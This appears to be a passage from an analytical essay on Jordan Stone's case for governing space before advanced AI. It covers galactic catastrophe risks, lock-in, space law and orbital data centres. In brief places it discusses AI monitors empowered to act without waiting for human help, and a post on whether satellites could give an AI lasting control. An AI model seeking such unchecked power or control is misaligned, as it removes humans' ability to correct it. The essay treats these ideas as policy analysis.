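3. It knows every route to a galactic existential risk or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to one.
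5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing one.
6. It can detect emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of them.

He says that the third, fourth and fifth more or less describe God, and that humanity might need a superintelligence to meet them. He wants a ban on interstellar travel until somebody solves the problem. He admits that the system has "very authoritarian vibes" and hopes a long reflection would find something better. On LessWrong, he called the ban more a personal preference than a strong opinion.

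Several readers thought much less would be enough. Finnveden and a commenter called Buck expected AI monitors to travel with the settlers and enforce a few laws. Jacob Watts imagined monitors that look only for forbidden weapons, delete their records of everything else, and alert the neighbours. Stone liked the idea but doubted that help could arrive in time, since an alert travels no faster than light and the nearest neighbour may be years away. A monitor that had to stop vacuum decay would need the power to act without waiting for help, and the settlers would then have to trust whoever controlled it.

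Another reader, Jelle Donders, hoped that settlers could outrun the danger. Donders reasoned that two probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no disaster could reach both. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds don't add up that way in relativity. Two probes that each travel at 0.7 times the speed of light move apart at about 0.94 times the speed of light, as measured from either one. The expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of each other's reach, but only after about 20 billion years.

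Parrack long opposed strong space governance because he feared tyranny and lock-in. He reluctantly accepted it on the condition that the enforcers have great power but very narrow permissions. Nobody has shown how to build such enforcers, and a mistake could be permanent, since Stone's second requirement rules out overthrowing them. Stone also suggests a back door that would allow a galactic catastrophe if the government failed to prevent astronomical suffering, which seems hard to reconcile with a system nobody can sidestep.

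He returned to the problem in February 2026 with *What to do in a vulnerable universe*. He now argues that disaster becomes inevitable only if space contains actors who are powerful, numerous and different from one another, so changing one of these three conditions would be enough to make it avoidable.

Humanity could limit power by capping the energy each settlement controls at less than it would need to start a catastrophe. But the cap wouldn't prevent dangers that need little energy, settlements could pool their shares, and somebody stronger would have to enforce it. Humanity could limit differences between settlements by having every star system run the same AI and take updates from a central authority, but this would create a single point of failure. Stone thinks differences might also shrink without enforcement if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions. He considers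 this one of the best reasons to be less alarmed.

The last option is to keep the number of actors small. Machines could harvest energy from other stars without anyone living there, or people could live in virtual worlds, unable to affect anything outside them, as Ord had suggested. This would use the galaxy's resources without creating billions of independent powers, but it is of little use to anyone who doubts that digital minds can be conscious.

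Stone doesn't choose between these plans. He expects a superintelligence to replace any plan made now, and he thinks work on AI alignment is a more practical response to the threat. All of the plans assume that humanity is alone. If other civilisations exist, staying at home would not limit the number of powerful actors, and Stone accepts that the case for expanding quickly would be stronger.

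## Would governing space before advanced AI arrives make a difference?

Stone expects a superintelligence to replace any plan people make now for governing the galaxy. If it would also replace rules for the Moon and the asteroids, there seems little point in writing them today, because an AI that shared human aims would write better ones and an AI that didn't would ignore them.

Yarrow Bouchard made this objection in a December 2025 Forum comment on *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* (2025), Bentham's Bulldog's blog summary of a Forethought paper. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years and then fits a century of progress into every decade. Ten years of work on space governance would then take one year, so people who waited for AGI would have their answers in year 11 instead of year 10. People who don't trust AGI with the job doubt either its capability or its safety, and Bouchard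 thinks they should work on that problem directly. Bouchard sees no more reason to prioritise space governance than drought-resistant crops or copyright reform.

This leaves out what happens in space during the extra year. The AI that speeds up the lawyers would also speed up the miners, and if industry doubles every month, a one-year head start could be decisive. Agreement may also take longer than research, because even if an AI could draft a treaty in an afternoon, governments would still have to sign it. Governments can move quickly when they want to. The Outer Space Treaty, the basic law of space, came into force in October 1967, about 16 months after the first American and Soviet drafts, but the two powers were mostly giving up things that neither had yet.

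### Fast technology without agreement

Stone replied to Bouchard the same day by describing futures between utopia and disaster, in which AI transforms technology but doesn't give people the wisdom to govern it or a reason to agree. For example, AI might be good at robotics but little else, or an AGI might serve only its owner.

Bouchard found it hard to imagine an AI that was vastly better than people at science but no better at law or diplomacy. That is a reasonable doubt about futures in which AI is powerful but narrow, but it doesn't apply to an AGI that serves only its owner, because a brilliant negotiator who works for one company will get a better deal for that company. Much alignment research aims to make AI do what its owner wants, so its success wouldn't remove this problem. The disagreement between Stone and Bouchard depends largely on how likely these futures are, but neither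 put a probability on any of them.

Bentham's Bulldog, summarising Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives a different reason to hurry. Once superintelligence exists, everyone will know who holds power, and the winner will have no reason to accept limits. Until then, nobody can be sure of winning, so everyone has some interest in a rule that stops any single actor from taking control. If that's right, a year's delay could prevent any agreement. This argument is better than Stone's own reply, although it weakens as soon as one country becomes confident of winning.

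### Would the lock-ins survive a superintelligence?

Stone also argues that some advantages in space would persist even if AGI transformed government. He names three kinds of lock-in, which concern access to resources, inherited institutions and military positions.

Access to resources means physical access to asteroids, fuel depots, the lunar poles and orbit itself. Most limits on that access look easy for a superintelligence to overcome. There are too many asteroids for one company to occupy, and if industry doubles every few months, a fuel depot built in 2030 will be insignificant by 2040. Sites with ice and near-constant sunlight at the Moon's poles are scarce, but an advanced industry could probably manage without them. Launch capacity is the exception, because a company that controlled nearly all of it when AI took off could decide who else got to start expanding into space, and a superintelligence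 that worked for that company would defend its advantage.

Institutions seem more durable. Stone expects governments with AGI to inherit whatever means of coordination exist when AGI arrives. An AI can propose a better rule, but those who benefit from the old one can refuse to change it. The Outer Space Treaty is some evidence that institutions last, since it predates the first Moon landing and still binds every major space power. However, no country has yet had much to gain by breaking it, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

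Military positions look the least likely to last. Stone's examples are autonomous interceptors and sensors at Lagrange points, where a spacecraft can hold its position with little fuel. A superintelligence could presumably design better weapons and find ways around the old ones. In a 2026 post on AI takeover, Stone concluded that satellites alone could not give an AI lasting control. Interceptors would matter most during the few years when a rival was trying to set up its first factories.

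A single superintelligence with authority over everyone could undo all three kinds of lock-in if it chose to. Several superintelligences with rival owners would each protect what their owners already had. The lock-ins therefore matter mainly in futures where AI leaves people divided, and they don't give Stone a separate argument for early work on space governance.

Bouchard also answered that if positions in space became permanent, so would dictatorships, class divisions and the dominance of existing companies in every industry on Earth, and that many of those matter more. Nobody can perfect the world in ten years, Bouchard argued, so it would be better to work on AGI itself. Bouchard is right that lock-in isn't special to space, but setting rules for owning space is much easier than ending a dictatorship, which means taking power from people who have it. Hardly anyone owns anything beyond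 Earth orbit yet, so a rule about ownership there would take little from anyone.

Stone thinks his case gets stronger if AGI takes longer to arrive. If it comes in 2030, there will be no asteroid mines to monopolise. If it comes nearer 2060, a few companies may already run large industries on the Moon and among the asteroids, and AI would multiply their lead. Building superintelligence might even require so much energy that space industry has to come first.

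Longer timelines make it more important to govern space before AGI arrives. But the work doesn't necessarily have to start now, because people with more than 30 years could wait until there was an industry to regulate and they understood it better. The risk in waiting is that by then the industry would have money and lobbyists.

### Who should choose?

Stone also worries about the values of whoever gets there first, arguing that the actor most likely to dominate space is not the one most likely to have good values. He offers little evidence, but a race does reward speed, secrecy and a willingness to take risks, none of which makes anyone wiser about how to use a star. The effect may be weak, since kind and careful people also have reasons to want more energy. Even so, Stone thinks humanity as a whole will probably fail to solve the hard moral questions, and a single hurried winner would presumably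 do worse.

He therefore concentrates on preventing a seizure of control and leaves the choice of final goals until later. He thinks this also answers a common objection to longtermist policy, that the effects of any law will fade over long periods. A rule that stops one company from taking over the Sun only has to hold during the decades when a takeover is possible.

But Stone doesn't think preventing a seizure of control is enough. He believes that some actor or group will eventually take control of the long-term future, and that unchecked competition for the galaxy would very probably be a catastrophe. Rules that only kept any one power from winning the Solar System would lead towards that competition. He wants control to pass to a broad group after a thoughtful, global discussion, which is much harder to arrange.

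Stone is wary of world government, the most direct way to govern space before advanced AI arrives. Posting as JordanStone, he said he doubted that people could bring one about, or predict the results if they did. He suggested that treaties, information sharing and panel discussions might be safer. They probably are, but it is hard to see how they would stop a company a few years from controlling most of the Sun's energy.

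### What does the law allow?

Stone says it is currently legal to seize power with a Dyson swarm, because every step has a precedent. Japan and NASA collected material from asteroids with the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions, and hardly anyone disputed their right to keep it. AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun and runs on sunlight.

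The law is less settled than these examples suggest. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of outer space, whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Lawyers disagree about whether this stops a company from owning what it mines, and Stone acknowledges in a footnote that many people think the treaty forbids mining.

A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space, but it doesn't give them ownership of an asteroid they mine. In 2020, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles under which extraction is likewise not in itself appropriation. Many more countries have signed since, but China and Russia have not. Few countries have joined a 1979 agreement that calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and the United States,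 Russia and China are not members.

Stone's precedents are also tiny compared with a Dyson swarm, and other parts of the treaty would apply as a project grew. Article VI makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space, so a company couldn't lawfully build a swarm without some government's approval. Article IX requires countries to consult one another before activities that could cause harmful interference, and shading a rival's solar collectors would surely qualify. A swarm that filled every useful orbit around the Sun might also count as appropriation by use, though no court has ruled on this and the treaty creates no enforcement body. So Stone is roughly right that the early steps are legal, at least under American law, but he overstates his case when he calls the whole project legal.

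Governments are already setting precedents on the Moon. The United States wants a base near the south pole, and so do China and Russia. Stone warned in *Space Governance is not a cause area* (2025) that the two sides disagree about how to claim a location. The Artemis Accords provide for safety zones, areas around a country's equipment where others are supposed to coordinate with it to avoid interference. These zones are meant to be temporary and confer no ownership, but a zone around a permanent base could last as long as the base.

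### Data centres in orbit

AI computing may be the next large industry in space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that SpaceX applied early that year to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, roughly 50 times the number of satellites now in orbit. China has 12 computing satellites in operation. Google plans to test a design called Project Suncatcher, and OpenAI has explored deals with rocket startups to launch its own data centres, according to The Spectator.

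The attraction is energy, because a solar panel in the right orbit gets almost continuous sunlight and produces three to five times as much power as it would at a good site on the ground. The main obstacle is the launch cost, about $1,500 per kilogram today. Forethought estimated what would happen if the launch cost fell. The last column covers one gigawatt of computing for five years, which would cost between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion on Earth.

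| Launch cost per kilogram | How orbit compares with Earth | Total cost in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | Solar power costs about the same as off-grid power on Earth | $48.2 billion |
| $100 | A whole data centre costs about the same | $35.0 billion |
| $50 | Solar power is cheaper than any current source on Earth | $30.3 billion |

Bouchard had dismissed the idea because of its cost. Even at $200 per kilogram, launching an ordinary solar panel would cost about $4,000, which is 10 to 30 times the price of a rooftop panel. But a data centre needs power day and night, and panels made for space are lighter. In Forethought's model, an array like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites weighs 17.6 kilograms for every kilowatt it supplies continuously. At $200 per kilogram, each kilowatt of capacity would cost about $3,500 to launch and $1,200 to make. Supplying the same power on Earth with solar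 panels, batteries and a gas turbine would cost about $5,600. The comparison is somewhat biased towards space, because the equipment on Earth should outlast the satellite's five years.

Chips account for $25.6 billion of the total wherever the data centre is, which limits the savings from cheap power. Nobody can replace broken chips in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent fail each year, so a data centre there would lose about 38 per cent of its computing power in five years. Slow links between satellites would make it hard to train the largest models in orbit, although satellites could still run finished models for users.

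Forethought expects orbital data centres to provide little of the world's computing before 2030. They could match costs on Earth within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship rocket stays on schedule, and might house most new capacity during the 2030s. These forecasts assume that transformative AI doesn't arrive, so they are of little use for predicting the futures that concern Stone most. They also depend on Starship being finished. When Forethought published them in May, SpaceX had caught and reused the rocket's booster but had not yet recovered its upper stage for reuse. Forethought's slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts reaching orbit in 2031, while its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts operating by the end of 2030.

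SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket on course to reach these prices soon, and its competitors appear to be three to five years behind. SpaceX also owns the AI company xAI. Forethought thinks it might make sense for SpaceX to build orbital data centres at a loss at first. It could secure customers, suppliers and orbital slots before anyone else had a comparable rocket, and keep that advantage long after they caught up. This is much like the resource lock-in that Stone fears, but it doesn't require AGI. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) also predicts that AI will worsen market concentration in the space sector.

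Still, satellites launched from Earth don't build copies of themselves, and 100 gigawatts is less than a thousand-trillionth of the Sun's output. Success in orbital computing would give a company rockets, money and experience, but the company would also need self-replicating industry to build a Dyson swarm.

Governments also have more control here than they would over asteroid mines. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Forethought warns that AI developers might exploit uncertainty about whose rules apply in orbit, but the bigger risk may be that companies look for a lenient country to register their satellites in, as shipowners do with ships.

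SpaceX also needs permission to launch. The Federal Aviation Administration has approved up to 145 Starship flights a year, enough to put about half a gigawatt of computing into orbit. Forethought says the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital data centres to become a substantial share of the total. The government could attach conditions when it raises the limit, but President Trump signed two orders in 2025 that push agencies to loosen the rules for commercial space companies.

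### Stone's proposals

Stone wants to spread longtermist ideas in the space sector, so that more people there take the ethics of large-scale expansion seriously. He wants inclusive and cautious rules for asteroid mining, space-based solar power and manufacturing in space, because he expects the rules for Dyson swarms to develop from them. He also encourages people to join space companies and influence them from within, as some people worried about AI have done at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants a ban on interstellar travel, but he doesn't propose blocking current space projects over abstract concerns.

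Rules for self-replicating machines look like the most promising of these ideas because they deal directly with the technology that could make a lead permanent, and no company depends on that technology yet. The drawback of joining a space company is that a talented employee may speed up the industry more than they change its direction.

Spreading ideas helps only if ignorance is the problem. David T, a Forum commenter who expected to have a say in research grants in this area, told Stone that enforcement was a bigger obstacle than neglect. Everyone in the sector knows that blowing up satellites is a terrible idea, but great powers have still tested weapons that do it. David T was wrong that a treaty bans these weapons, since the Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. But the tests show that awareness alone doesn't restrain governments.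 Another commenter, David Manheim, thought that giving the subject a small share of effective altruism's total effort could still have huge benefits in many possible futures.

The share is certainly small. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that 400 to 500 people worked in the whole field. It found fewer than five who studied the subject from a longtermist perspective, and their combined work amounted to perhaps one full-time job. Stone's more recent estimate is about three.

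The Space Futures Initiative tried to build the field earlier, aiming to share longtermist ideas with the space community and research systems of governance. Interest later declined, which Stone attributes partly to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had funded the group. Many of the people involved moved to AI safety or s-risks. The lack of researchers may therefore reflect lost funding as much as a judgement that the work was pointless.

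With so few people, it would make sense to start with American launch and satellite licences. A handful of officials will decide on them within a few years, and the organisation Stone is founding already lists orbital data centres as a research topic. But licences are a poor substitute for the inclusive rules he wants. Other countries would have no vote, and a later administration could reverse this one's decisions.
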